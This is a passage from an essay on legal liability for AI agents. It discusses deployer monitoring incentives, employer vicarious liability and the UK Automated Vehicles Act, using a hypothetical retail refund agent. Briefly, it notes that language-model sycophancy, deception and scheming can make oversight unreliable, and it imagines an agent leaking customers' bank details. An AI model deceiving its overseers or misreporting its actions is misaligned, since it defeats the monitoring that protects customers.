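Suppose the retailer, the developer, the firm that packaged the agent and the firm that processes the payments each pay a quarter of the damages. The retailer's monitoring still costs it 15 a month and prevents harm of 48, but the retailer now saves only a quarter of that, or 12. It stops monitoring because that saves it 3 a month, even though the four companies and their victims are together worse off by 33.

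Shavell shows that this is a general problem when several parties act independently and divide the damages under strict liability. Each pays the full cost of its own precautions but saves only its share of the damages they prevent. A party will still take a precaution if its share is large enough. In this example, a retailer that paid half the damages would spend 15 to save 24, but it would stop if its share fell below about 31%.

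Naming the retailer as the one company that pays solves the problem if the retailer can take the precaution itself and bears the whole cost. If it pays first and then automatically recovers three-quarters from the others, its share falls back to a quarter, although a court that reduced the recovery for careless retailers would restore some of the incentive. Naming only the retailer also weakens the developer's incentive to improve the model, because a safer model would not reduce what the developer pays in damages. The retailer could pay the developer for a safer model, since companies that act together have good reason to minimise their joint costs, but a small shop on standard terms would have little chance of arranging this.

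A well-functioning negligence rule can also solve this problem, without naming a company. Each of the four companies escapes liability by taking reasonable care, and a company that is the only careless one pays for the whole loss instead of a quarter of it. Shavell finds negligence superior to strict liability in this situation. But the court has to know the right level of care for every company and find out which fell short, which is difficult with an AI agent. Naming one company spares the court that work but lets the others off.

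### The deployer's choice of scope and monitoring

A deployer decides how widely to use its agent and how closely to watch it, and each decision affects the other. A simple model supposes that it chooses scope s and monitoring m to maximise

V(s) − C(m, s) − kH(m, s)

V is the agent's value to the business, C is the cost of monitoring, H is the expected harm to others, and kH is the amount the deployer expects to pay for that harm. If k is 1, the deployer expects to pay for all of the harm, and if k is 2, it expects damages, fines and lost business to total twice the harm.

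With a wide scope, the refund agent can refund any amount and change orders and customer accounts. It is worth 70, does harm of 60 if unmonitored, and costs 15 to monitor. With a narrow scope, it can refund only small sums. It is worth 40, does harm of 10 if unmonitored, and costs 3 to monitor. If monitoring removes 80% of the harm and k is 1, the wide, monitored agent leaves the retailer with 70 − 15 − 12 = 43. The table gives the retailer's payoff for each option, with its choice in bold.

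| Share paid (k) | Harm that monitoring removes | Wide, unmonitored | Wide, monitored | Narrow, unmonitored | Narrow, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | **55** | 52 | 37.5 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 80% | 10 | **43** | 30 | 35 |
| 2 | 80% | −50 | 31 | 20 | **33** |
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 7 | **30** | 29 |

A retailer that expects to pay for a quarter of the harm its agent causes (k = 0.25) gives the agent a wide scope and does not monitor it. Once k rises past about 0.31, the retailer starts to monitor but keeps the wide scope. When k reaches 1.8, even the harm its staff miss becomes too expensive, so it narrows the agent's job. So when monitoring works well, more liability leads first to monitoring and only later to a narrower scope.

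When monitoring works badly, the retailer skips the middle stage. In the last row, monitoring the wide agent costs 15 and prevents harm of only 12, so the retailer switches directly from a wide, unmonitored agent to a narrow, unmonitored one once k passes 0.6. The same law could therefore lead one deployer to monitor its agent and another only to narrow its agent's scope, depending on how many of the agent's mistakes a person can catch in time.

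Narrowing is efficient when it raises the total value to everyone, counting all the harm no matter who pays for it. The rows with k at 1 show this total. In the last row, the narrow agent is worth 30 and the wide one at most 10, so narrowing is efficient. When monitoring removes 80% of the harm, the wide, monitored agent has the highest total, at 43. A retailer with k at 2 still chooses the narrow, monitored agent, which is worth 35 (40 − 3 − 2), so the excessive narrowing wastes 8 a month. Too little liability wastes more in this example, 33 a month, because the wide, unmonitored agent is worth only 10. With other figures, too much liability could waste more.

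Full liability can also lead a deployer to narrow an agent's job too much if other people share in its benefits. V includes only what the retailer earns. Suppose the wide agent also saves customers time worth 25, which the retailer cannot charge for, and the narrow one saves them none. In the last row, the wide, unmonitored agent would then be worth 35 to everyone together, more than any alternative, but the retailer would still choose the narrow one.

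The share k can exceed 1 if courts add punitive damages or regulators add fines, or if a company must pay for harm it did not cause. Shavell warns that both situations lead to too much care and too little activity. A named deployer would pay for harm it did not cause if, for example, a court blamed its agent for every payment that went missing.

### Why a deployer may expect to pay too little

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Suppose the wide agent has a 1% chance each month of causing a $6 million loss, which still averages $60,000 a month. A retailer with only $1.5 million can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay $15,000 a month, and k is 0.25. It behaves as in the first row of the table, and doubling the damages would not change its behavior because it already could not pay the full amount.

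Naming a deployer that can't pay damages as the only liable party is worse than naming nobody if it protects a rich developer. A large company could also avoid paying damages by having a thinly funded subsidiary or contractor deploy the agent, as some employers have done with dangerous work. A register could admit only deployers with enough assets or insurance, much as nuclear operators have to be insured.

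Undetected harm also lowers k. Shavell mentions pollution that nobody can trace and losses too small to justify a lawsuit. Similarly, an unbranded AI agent that sends fifty messages is hard to trace, and a wrongly refused $30 refund is too small to sue over. A register helps people trace the agent, which raises k without changing damages, but it doesn't help a customer who never learns that the shop owed her money.

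The textbook remedy is to multiply the damages. If injurers pay for only one case in four, fourfold damages bring k back to 1. With AI agents, however, monitoring can itself reveal harm. Suppose that a quarter of the harm is discovered if the retailer keeps no records, and all of it if the retailer monitors. With ordinary damages, the wide agent yields 55 unmonitored and 43 monitored, so the retailer prefers not to monitor. With fourfold damages for everyone, the wide agent yields 10 unmonitored and 7 monitored, so the retailer switches to a narrow, unmonitored agent, which yields 30. This removes the danger, but the retailer still doesn't monitor. To encourage monitoring, a court would have to reserve the multiplier for companies that kept poor records, or reduce it for those that reported the harm themselves.

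### A formal model of developer and user liability

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare liability for the developer of an AI system with liability for the expert who uses it, such as a doctor or lawyer. The expert chooses between a safe course that harms nobody and a risky one that pays better but may harm a client. The AI advises on the choice but sometimes hallucinates, which makes its advice no better than a coin toss. The expert can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm. If the client is harmed, the expert's reputation suffers regardless of who pays the damages. The developer can spend money to make the AI more accurate, but the expert cannot observe whether it has.

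In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a liable expert checks exactly as much as is best for society, because the expert bears all the consequences of not checking. They illustrate the model with a risky course that has a benefit of 4 and a 30% chance of doing harm of 20. If harm occurs, the expert also loses 4 in reputation. Each check reduces the expert's payoff by 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. With these values, their formulas imply that a liable expert sticks to the safe course if the AI is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks favourable advice if it is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and follows the advice unchecked above that. If the developer is liable instead, the same expert follows all favourable advice without checking it.

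Reputation complicates this result. Experts with a lot of reputation to lose may keep checking the AI's advice even when the developer pays the damages. They may even check advice from an AI so poor that a liable expert would have ignored it and taken the safe course. Developer liability can also discourage such experts from using the AI at all, because those who know they won't check its advice may prefer the safe course to protect their reputations.

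A serious drawback of making the expert liable is that the developer then spends nothing on accuracy. Buyers cannot see an improvement, so they won't pay more for it, and the developer faces no damages if it doesn't make one. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be the better rule only where it leads to checking. Once the AI is accurate enough that nobody would check it under either rule, the developer should be liable. The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves.

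If buyers could observe the AI's accuracy, the conflict would vanish, and holding the expert liable would lead the expert to check the right amount and the developer to invest the right amount. By this reasoning, independent, published tests of models would strengthen the case for naming the deployer. Such tests seem more promising than dividing the damages, because in the model a larger share for the expert improves the checking but weakens the developer's investment.

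Two results are less intuitive. An expert who gets better at catching hallucinations may get a less accurate AI, because the developer expects to pay for fewer mistakes and so spends less on preventing them. A general improvement in the technology can also leave the developer and the expert worse off, if the expert stops checking while checking is still worthwhile.

De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule under which the expert is liable unless they checked, in which case the developer pays. This rule leads to more checking than is worthwhile, some of it done only to shift liability to the developer. The rule also requires proof that the check took place. A retailer using a refund agent could probably supply that proof by having staff click "approve" on everything.

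The comparison with AI agents is imperfect because the expert sees each piece of advice before anything happens, while a refund agent pays or refuses first and staff read a sample later. Approving every refund beforehand would use up much of the saving that made the agent attractive. The expert's safe course does resemble a narrow scope, though, and a liable expert takes it when the AI is poor and checking cannot make up for that. The last row of the table shows the same pattern.

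The model also assumes that both sides can pay in full. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that if one of them could not, the best rule would change and regulation in advance might become necessary. They cite an older model by Hay and Spier (2005), in which it may be desirable to make a manufacturer pay whatever its customers cannot. If that rule were applied to agents, the named retailer would pay first and the developer would cover any shortfall. The retailer would still have a reason to monitor, and the developer would have a reason to care which retailers it sold to.

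### Herbosch's case for the existing rules

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary liability law can give developers and deployers the right incentives with a few adjustments. Negligence law covers only foreseeable harm, but Herbosch argues that only the type of harm must be foreseeable. For example, a deployer can predict that a refund agent will refuse some valid claims, even if it can't predict which ones. This argument responds to critics, who often say that AI agents are too unpredictable for negligence law.

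Critics also say victims will be unable to prove what caused their loss, since even a well-made agent makes mistakes. Herbosch compares this with medicine, where a badly treated patient might have died anyway. In such cases, some courts award damages in proportion to the chance of recovery the patient lost, and they could do the same for harm caused by AI.

He would hold developers strictly liable for most of the harm their agents do, and deployers liable for negligence. The deployer's duty would grow with its knowledge. A doctor who has a simple tool for reading scans, and full information about its error rate, would face something close to strict liability, while the owner of a self-driving car, who cannot understand all its weaknesses, would face much less liability. Developers would have a reason to explain their agents' limits, because a well-informed deployer takes over part of the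 responsibility. Deployers would have a reason to choose suitable agents, supervise them and keep logs, because without logs they would struggle to show that they had been careful. A retailer that wrote its agent's instructions and chose its tools would presumably owe a high standard of care, so the law would come fairly close to establishing a responsible deployer without a register.

The main weakness of this scheme is that a court looking only at monitoring gives a retailer no reason to narrow its agent's job. Shavell found the same weakness in negligence generally. Courts often use the Learned Hand test, under which a precaution is necessary only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. In the last row of the table, monitoring the wide agent costs 15 and prevents harm of 12, so a retailer that does not monitor is not negligent. It can run the wide agent unmonitored and keep the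 full 70 while its victims lose 60, even though narrowing the agent's job would leave everyone together 20 better off.

Herbosch has a possible answer. He would also have courts ask whether the deployer could reasonably rely on this agent for this task. Under that test, giving the agent the wide job would itself be negligent, because narrowing the job costs the retailer 30 in lost value and prevents harm of 50. This works in principle, but the court would need to know what the retailer earns from each version of its agent, and Shavell suggests that courts leave activity levels out of negligence because they are so hard to judge. Herbosch concedes that, because negligence law limits the care it demands, deployers may have too little incentive to act responsibly. He also notes that American law has no general duty of care covering all deployers.

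A duty that grows with knowledge can also reward a deployer for not looking, as can the AI Agent Accountability Act's test for operators. Strict liability for a named deployer avoids both difficulties because no court has to decide what the retailer knew or how wide the agent's job should have been. Herbosch rejects it as too inflexible because it would treat a shop that could not have understood the model like a bank with its own AI engineers. The shop may well have a fair complaint about who pays, but it can lower the refund limit without understanding the model.

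## What does employers' liability for their workers show?

If a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist while working, the cyclist can claim compensation from the driver's employer. The employer has to pay even if it checked the driver's record, trained her well and put a camera in the van. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is the most familiar form of vicarious liability, under which one party answers for a wrong that another commits while acting for it. A law that held a named deployer responsible for an AI agent would treat the deployer much like an employer, and courts have generations of experience with employers' liability.

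### When the employer pays

An employer is vicariously liable only if a worker commits a wrong in the course of the job. American courts read "in the course of the job" broadly. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, note that companies are liable for salesmen, clerks and truck drivers, even those who break company policy or disobey express instructions. In 1989 a federal appeals court held that a compliance programme, "however extensive", would not shield the film company Twentieth Century Fox from criminal liability for its employees' actions.

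An employer is usually not liable if the worker was pursuing his own purposes. An internal auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. He had the data only because his job was to pass it to the company's outside auditors. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless decided in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company, not doing its business.

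An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing a worker (negligent hiring) or supervising one (negligent supervision). Good supervision is a defence to such claims. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply both claims to AI. A retailer that picked an unsuitable refund agent might be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then handed part of the work to other agents it had chosen, they think negligent supervision would be the more likely claim.

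Independent contractors are a large exception to vicarious liability. A company is generally not liable for the wrongs of a courier firm it hires to deliver kettles, for example. To tell contractors from employees, courts look at the contract and at how much control the company exercises over the work. The company still has some duties when it hires a contractor, including duties for inherently dangerous work and duties that the law does not let anyone delegate.

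### Why charge the employer?

Most workers cannot pay for the harm they might do. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, first assumes that they can, and that contracts cost nothing to write and enforce. Under those assumptions it hardly matters whom the law holds liable, because employer and worker will agree between themselves who bears the loss. Vicarious liability makes a difference when the worker has too little money to cover the harm or when bargaining costs too much.

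Suppose a driver has $20,000 in savings, and a serious accident would cost its victims $500,000. Taking a safer route uses time worth $300 to him over the year and lowers the chance of an accident by one in a thousand. The safer route is worth taking because it saves the victims $500 on average, but it lowers the driver's expected loss by only $20. A liable employer would gain by ordering him to take the safer route and paying him for the time.

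An employer's orders work only if the employer can tell whether the worker obeys them. Sykes finds a strong case for vicarious liability when the employer can monitor workers at little cost. The employer can then tell workers what to do and dismiss those who disobey. The threat of dismissal works even on a worker with no savings, because he still wants his wages.

An employer that cannot see how the driver drives can only reward or penalise him according to whether accidents happen. Extra penalties do not deter a worker who is already bankrupt after a large accident, because he has nothing more to lose. Vicarious liability could even make him less careful. It makes each worker more expensive to employ, which may push wages down, and a worker who earns less has less to lose. Sykes doubts that this effect often outweighs the benefits. For instance, the employer can pay bonuses for a clean record,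 or penalise a small accident by more than the damage it caused, which a court cannot do.

Most jobs fall in between, and the employer makes spot checks. The refund agent also falls in this middle group. The retailer can record everything the agent does in its systems at little cost, and more completely than it could record a clerk's work, but it still has to pay people to read the records. On Sykes's reasoning, cheaper review would strengthen the case for holding the deployer liable.

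### How liability can discourage monitoring

An employer that looks for wrongdoing by its workers may find some and then be held liable for it. Arlen (1994) modeled this problem mathematically in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman built a general theory of corporate liability around it.

According to Arlen and Kraakman, monitoring lowers a company's expected liability by deterring some workers from wrongdoing, but raises it by producing evidence of the wrongs that still happen, which prosecutors can demand. They give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' telephone calls to catch fraud. The American government obtained evidence against one such firm, Princeton Newport, from the firm's own documents and tapes of its traders' calls.

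In their numerical case, five workers commit a wrong if nobody monitors, and the authorities detect one wrong in five. With monitoring, only three workers commit a wrong, but the authorities detect half of the wrongs. The company therefore expects to pay one fine if it doesn't monitor, and one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring if it does. So it doesn't monitor, and raising the fine would only increase the extra expense of monitoring.

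In the table, each wrong does $100,000 of harm and monitoring costs $50,000 (both figures are invented). The total cost to everyone is $500,000 without monitoring and $350,000 with it, so society would be better off if the company monitored.

| Rule | Fine for each detected wrong | Company expects to pay, unmonitored | Company expects to pay, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, lower fine | $200,000 | $200,000 | $350,000 |
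| Strict liability, higher fine | $500,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Liable only if it failed to monitor | $500,000 or nothing | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Liable either way, with a lower fine if it monitored | $500,000 or $200,000 | $500,000 | $350,000 |

Under the third rule the company monitors, but it pays nothing for the three wrongs that still happen, so it has too little reason to cut back risky business. Negligence has the same weakness. Arlen and Kraakman prefer the fourth rule, which they call composite liability. Each fine equals the $100,000 harm divided by the chance of detection. That chance is a fifth if the company did not monitor and a half if it did, so the fines are $500,000 and $200,000. The company's expected costs then match society's in both columns, and it chooses to monitor.

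Besides monitoring, the company is expected to investigate suspicions and report what it finds. Suppose the fine is $200,000 for a wrong it reports and $500,000 for one it conceals. If the authorities would find a concealed wrong only a quarter of the time, keeping quiet costs an expected $125,000, which is $75,000 less than reporting. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $800,000 before reporting became cheaper.

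Some companies could not pay fines of that size, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. They suggest that the government could regularly inspect monitoring at companies that are likely to be insolvent, and penalise poor monitoring before anyone is hurt.

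Another remedy is to keep the company's own findings out of court. By the end of 1996 at least 18 American states had given environmental audits some protection of this kind, and airlines have a similar arrangement for safety reports. Arlen and Kraakman are sceptical of the audit laws. A privilege that covers everyone also stops prosecutors from using the findings against the guilty workers. A privilege that covers only the company requires the company to trust that officials who learn of a wrong will ignore it.

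Composite liability, like negligence, has the difficulty that a court must judge how good the monitoring was. Since 1991, American federal sentencing guidelines have lowered penalties for companies with compliance programmes, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the version they studied gave poor incentives to monitor and report. Coffee (2022) reports a similar worry among a newer group of critics, who oppose harsh corporate penalties because they think these are likely to reduce monitoring and spending on compliance.

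The problem is worst for wrongs that would otherwise stay hidden. If the agent refuses a customer a refund, the customer already knows, so the retailer adds little to its exposure by reading the conversation. But if the agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, the customer may never find out unless the retailer checks the conversation.

Arlen and Kraakman also separate these "policing measures" from "preventive measures", which make a wrong harder to commit without making it easier to detect. Their examples include tighter security at drug warehouses and strict controls on who can pay out cash. A £20 refund limit is also a preventive measure. Strict liability encourages such measures without any perverse effect, because they prevent harm without creating evidence. A deployer that pays the same for every discovered wrong, however well it monitored, may therefore find it cheaper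 to narrow its agent's job than to watch the agent do a larger one. This reason to expect narrowing is more specific than a general fear of being sued, and a law could remove it. The named deployer could always compensate the victims, and a regulator could add a fine only if the deployer had failed to monitor or had hidden what it found.

### Contractors and subsidiaries

A company can also reduce its liability by hiring contractors to do the work. Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue in *Beyond Master-Servant* that the contractor exception encourages companies to hire contractors with too few assets to pay damages. It also discourages companies from taking direct control of the work, even where control is the most efficient way to prevent accidents. A retailer that tells couriers which routes to take and tracks their speed starts to look like their employer and may have to pay for their crashes,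 so it can reduce its legal risk by knowing less about how they drive.

The same thing could happen with AI agents if liability fell on whichever company controlled the agent in practice. A retailer might then buy a sealed refund service, decline access to the logs and argue that the supplier was liable. A register would prevent this if the retailer remained listed however little control it kept. In effect, the retailer could not delegate its duty, which is nearly the position under British consumer law already.

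Dangerous work can also move into small companies. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, compared American industries that exposed workers to different degrees of danger, during a period when companies faced growing liability for diseases that appear years after exposure. They estimated that efforts to avoid liability had raised the number of small companies in the American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Other changes in those years could also have favoured small companies, and the number of companies does not measure how careful they were. Still, an effect even half as large would matter for a register of deployers, because it costs much less to set up a company that runs software than one that runs a chemical plant.

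Better evidence comes from a study of pollution by subsidiaries. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that, broadly, a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution only if the parent abused the corporate form or itself ran the polluting operations. Some lower courts had held parents liable more readily than others, so the ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared subsidiaries in both groups before and after the decision. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others.

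Akey and Appel's evidence suggests that the increase came from lower investment in pollution controls rather than higher production. Parent companies' liability therefore seems to have mainly affected how much care was taken, with little effect on the amount of business. That is mildly encouraging for the hope that a liable deployer would spend more on oversight before cutting back its agent's work. But filters and treatment equipment prevent pollution without exposing anyone's past wrongs, so the finding does not address Arlen and Kraakman's problem. The comparison is also limited because a deployer can narrow an agent's job in an afternoon, more easily than a factory can halve its output.

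Neither study measured how closely anyone supervised workers, which would be the best comparison for monitoring an AI agent. According to a 2021 article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, companies had substantially expanded their compliance programmes, but the programmes' effectiveness deserved more study. The belief that liable employers supervise better therefore seems to rest more on theory than on measurement.

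### A worker with no savings and no fear of dismissal

An AI agent is an extreme case of Sykes's penniless worker, since it owns nothing and cannot be sued, which strengthens the argument for holding its deployer liable. The deployer also cannot recover the money from the agent afterwards, but Sykes notes that employers very rarely pursue their own workers for it, so this difference matters less than it may seem.

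*Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that the law governing human agents relies on their fear of losing money, reputation and freedom, and that AI agents don't respond to liability in this way. In Arlen and Kraakman's theory, monitoring reduces wrongdoing mostly by deterring workers. If deterrence were its only benefit, a deployer would have no reason to monitor AI agents.

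But a deployer can correct an agent, which is often more effective than deterring a worker. In Arlen and Kraakman's numerical example, monitoring makes each wrong two and a half times as likely to be detected, so it lowers the expected fines only if it prevents more than 60% of the wrongs, and it prevents 40%. Monitoring might exceed that threshold more easily with a refund agent than with a team of brokers. When a brokerage catches one dishonest broker, the others may carry on, but a retailer that finds its agent giving bank details to anyone who claims to be the account holder can stop this in every conversation with a single change. If monitoring cut the wrongs from five to one, the retailer's expected payment would fall from one fine to half a fine, and strict liability would give it a financial reason to monitor as long as monitoring cost less than half a fine.

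This depends on how repeatable the fault is. The retailer can permanently fix a bad instruction, but scattered errors with no common cause are more like a tired clerk's occasional lapses. Some of the most useful corrections have to come from the developer, which may be slow to make them.

An employer can also scare its staff by announcing that it reviews calls, then save money by reviewing none. Workers who see through the bluff are not deterred. A deployer of software has little to gain from such a bluff, because only an actual review will find the software's faults. Gabison and Xian warn, however, that sycophancy, deception and scheming by language models can make oversight unreliable. A retailer should therefore check what its agent did in the payment system as well as what the agent reported.

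Reporting is also less effective when the wrongdoer is an AI agent. When a brokerage reports a fraud, prosecutors can charge the broker. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) explains the development of corporate criminal law by how the risk of liability shifts between companies and their workers. None of that risk can shift to an AI agent. A report can still help, since other retailers may be using the same model, but the deployer has no culprit to hand over in exchange for a lower fine.

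### Can an AI agent commit a wrong?

Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for a worker's wrong, so it applies only if the worker has committed one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues that an AI agent cannot commit a wrong under current law, because only persons have legal duties and it is not a person. He and a co-author wrote that saying AI systems should follow the law is a bit like saying that "cows should follow the law". If the refund agent carelessly sends out bank details, it has broken no duty of its own, so the retailer is not vicariously liable.

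O'Keefe compares two ways to close this gap. Under the "fictive" approach, a court asks whether the agent's conduct would have been illegal if a human had done the same. This requires no new legal category, and O'Keefe accepts that courts could use it for respondeat superior. The "actual" approach, which he prefers, makes the agent a legal actor with duties of its own but no rights. His main reason is that AI agents will increasingly do things no human can, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memory or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A jury has little basis for deciding whether a person who did these things would have been careless. Legislators may also want rules that apply only to AI agents, and comparing agents with humans doesn't help courts apply such rules.

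His proposal grew out of a wider one by O'Keefe et al. (2025), who want developers to design agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to comply rigorously with core laws even when their principals would prefer otherwise. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers it workable to give agents legal duties without legal personhood, and compares this with Spanish law's treatment of entities that lack legal personality. Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful that agents would keep obeying the law, because of research on alignment. If they might not, somebody still has to monitor them and pay for any harm they cause, whatever duties the law assigns to the software.

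In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) compare AI programs to agents that have no intentions but create risks. They would hold the people and companies that use these programs directly to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability. Replacing a human with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care, so a retailer that would be liable for a clerk's careless refusal should also be liable for the same refusal by software. They would also hold people liable for negligently employing an AI program that lacks proper training and regulation, much as employers are liable for poor supervision. This negligence claim does not require the AI to have done anything unlawful, because the carelessness is the deployer's own.

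Ayres and Balkin's rule against lighter duties is easiest to apply when the agent does a clerk's job at roughly a clerk's pace, and harder when it decides 10,000 refunds a day with fewer errors than any clerk. A court could compare each mistake with what a careful person would have done and find the retailer liable for most of them, or it could look at the error rate and excuse them all. The first approach would bring the rule closer to strict liability. O'Keefe's objection to human comparisons has some force here.

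Other scholars think courts can extend existing doctrine further. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has always inferred and even invented intent when it served a purpose, as it does for corporations, so courts could attribute an AI agent's conduct to an identifiable human principal through respondeat superior and related rules. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to gather the evidence. A court would use the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for care. It would then trace how the choices of developers, deployers and users led to the harm, and divide the blame among them.

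That could produce fairer shares than naming one company, but it happens after the harm and requires reconstructing in detail how the system worked. Mukherjee and Chang's example suggests why a deployer might prefer to wait for it. A user asks an agent for a market report, and the agent sets up other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. In copyright law, vicarious liability depends on the right and ability to supervise, and the user can say he lacked that ability. A deployer that builds better controls would weaken the same defence, so the rule penalises it for being able to intervene.

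A court has to know whose agent an AI is before it can apply any of these theories, and that is hard to settle when many parties are involved. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who asks an airline's AI agent to book a cheap flight. The traveller is at best the airline's customer and not the agent's principal, however helpful the agent seems. The paper also considers a firm that sells new authors representation by AI agents, and concludes that the firm must be the legal agent and take full responsibility. Both answers are sensible, but each took some analysis, and a register entry would identify the responsible party without it.

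The scope of employment would also need a new test. A refund agent has no grudge, so a court might treat everything it does as part of its job. The retailer would reply that breaking into another shop's order system is as far from handling refunds as the Morrisons leak was from auditing. Mukherjee and Chang recall how Roman law limited a master's liability. A master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for those dealings only up to the fund's value, unless he had ordered the transaction himself. A similar cap based on an AI agent's spending limit would work poorly, because an agent with a budget of £100 can still leak the bank details of every customer it can look up. It would be better to make the deployer liable for whatever the agent does with the access it was given.

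A statute could avoid most of these questions by making the named deployer strictly liable for harm that its agent causes.

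## How do automated vehicle laws name a responsible company?

Traffic law relies on a driver whom the courts can fine, ban or imprison, and a self-driving car has none. Some years before they turned to AI agents, legislators therefore had to decide who is responsible for software that acts on its own. In Britain, UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) makes one named company responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. Most of the Act's ideas come from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the report of a four-year review by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend changes to the law.

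The Law Commissions' review drew on research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves. Someone who is not watching the road cannot respond properly to what happens on it, and the Commissions thought such a person should not be held responsible for failing to notice it. The person in the driving seat would therefore be immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding and careless driving while an approved self-driving feature is on. They would still have to insure the car, and to take over if it gave a clear and timely warning. German law requires such a person to react to "obvious circumstances" even without a warning, and French law requires them to react to emergency vehicles. The Commissions rejected both rules as too demanding for someone who is allowed to stop watching the road and may not hear a siren over loud music. A clerk who nominally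 supervises thousands of refund decisions a day is in a similar position.

If the person in the driving seat is not held responsible, someone else must be, and several companies may have built the car. The Law Commissions wanted a single registered entity, whatever the companies' internal arrangements, to be "the first point of reference in the event of problems". They considered this entity crucial to "a workable system of monitoring and sanctions". The argument for naming one company in nuclear power was different, because the main aims there were to save on insurance and lawsuits.

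### A permit for stated places and conditions

To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and no person is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

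A car can pass the test for one place or kind of weather and fail it for another. The authorisation must state where and in what circumstances each feature passes, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a responsible person on board. In effect, the authorisation gives the operational design domain legal force. A similar permit for the refund agent might fix its £100 limit, and the retailer could not raise the limit to £500 without going back to the authority.

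Software changes make such a permit harder to administer. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the Department for Transport asked when a change to a vehicle's software or functions should require a new authorisation. The question would be more pressing for AI agents, because a developer may change a model several times a year. An authority could not re-examine every change without becoming a bottleneck, but if it examined none, its permit would soon be based on a version of the system no longer in use.

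The law defines self-driving by the absence of a human monitor, meaning a person who stands ready to take the wheel. The company behind the car must still track how its vehicles perform and correct them, which fits the law's aim of improving oversight. A retailer can likewise read its AI agent's conversations from last week without approving each refund beforehand.

### The authorised self-driving entity

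Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test after sale. A public register records the entity for each authorisation. Under the Act, an authorisation takes effect only when it appears in the register. The Secretary of State must update the register after any suspension or withdrawal.

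A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can start tracing the responsible company from the car's number plate. AI agents have no number plates, so a register of deployers would also need some mark that lets an outsider match an agent's messages to an entry.

The entity is closer to the developer of an AI agent than to its deployer. According to the Law Commissions, it may be the vehicle manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, but it must have been closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety. A taxi firm that only bought the cars would not qualify. The British example therefore gives little support for naming a retailer that buys a sealed refund service, and more for naming one that has assembled and tested its own agent.

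The entity must be of good repute, of good financial standing and capable of carrying out its duties competently. The Department for Transport has suggested that officials could judge good repute by looking at criminal convictions and past discipline by regulators. It has also suggested that the entity might show competence by submitting a documented safety management system, an organisation's process for finding hazards, reducing risks and checking that its measures work.

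Good financial standing means having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator's demands, and pay penalties and compensation orders. During the Law Commissions' review, some respondents worried that this test would shut out smaller companies. Oxbotica, which develops self-driving software, proposed that the entity buy insurance instead. The Law Commissions agreed that insurance could replace cash reserves, and the department would also consider an overdraft.

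The financial test addresses the judgment-proof problem by excluding companies that could not pay from the start. But the substitutes for cash have different weaknesses. Insurance can pay a claim but does not usually pay an engineer to correct the software, and a bank may withdraw an overdraft just when the company gets into trouble. Similarly, an AI deployer could hold a large insurance policy but employ nobody to read its logs. A register of deployers would therefore do better to require separate proof that a company can pay for harm and that it can pay for monitoring.

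Regulations may also require the entity to nominate an individual, with his or her consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the entity commits an offence by giving false safety information or withholding information it had to provide, the nominated individual commits the offence too, unless he or she proves that he or she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is also liable. The nominated individual is responsible for the information, not for the crash. This limit is sensible because one person can check whether a report is complete but can hardly guarantee how a whole fleet will drive.

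### The licensed operator

Some vehicles, such as driverless taxis and empty delivery vans, will travel with no responsible person aboard. For these journeys, the Act lets the government license a second kind of company, the "no-user-in-charge operator". The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and it must pass the same three tests as the entity.

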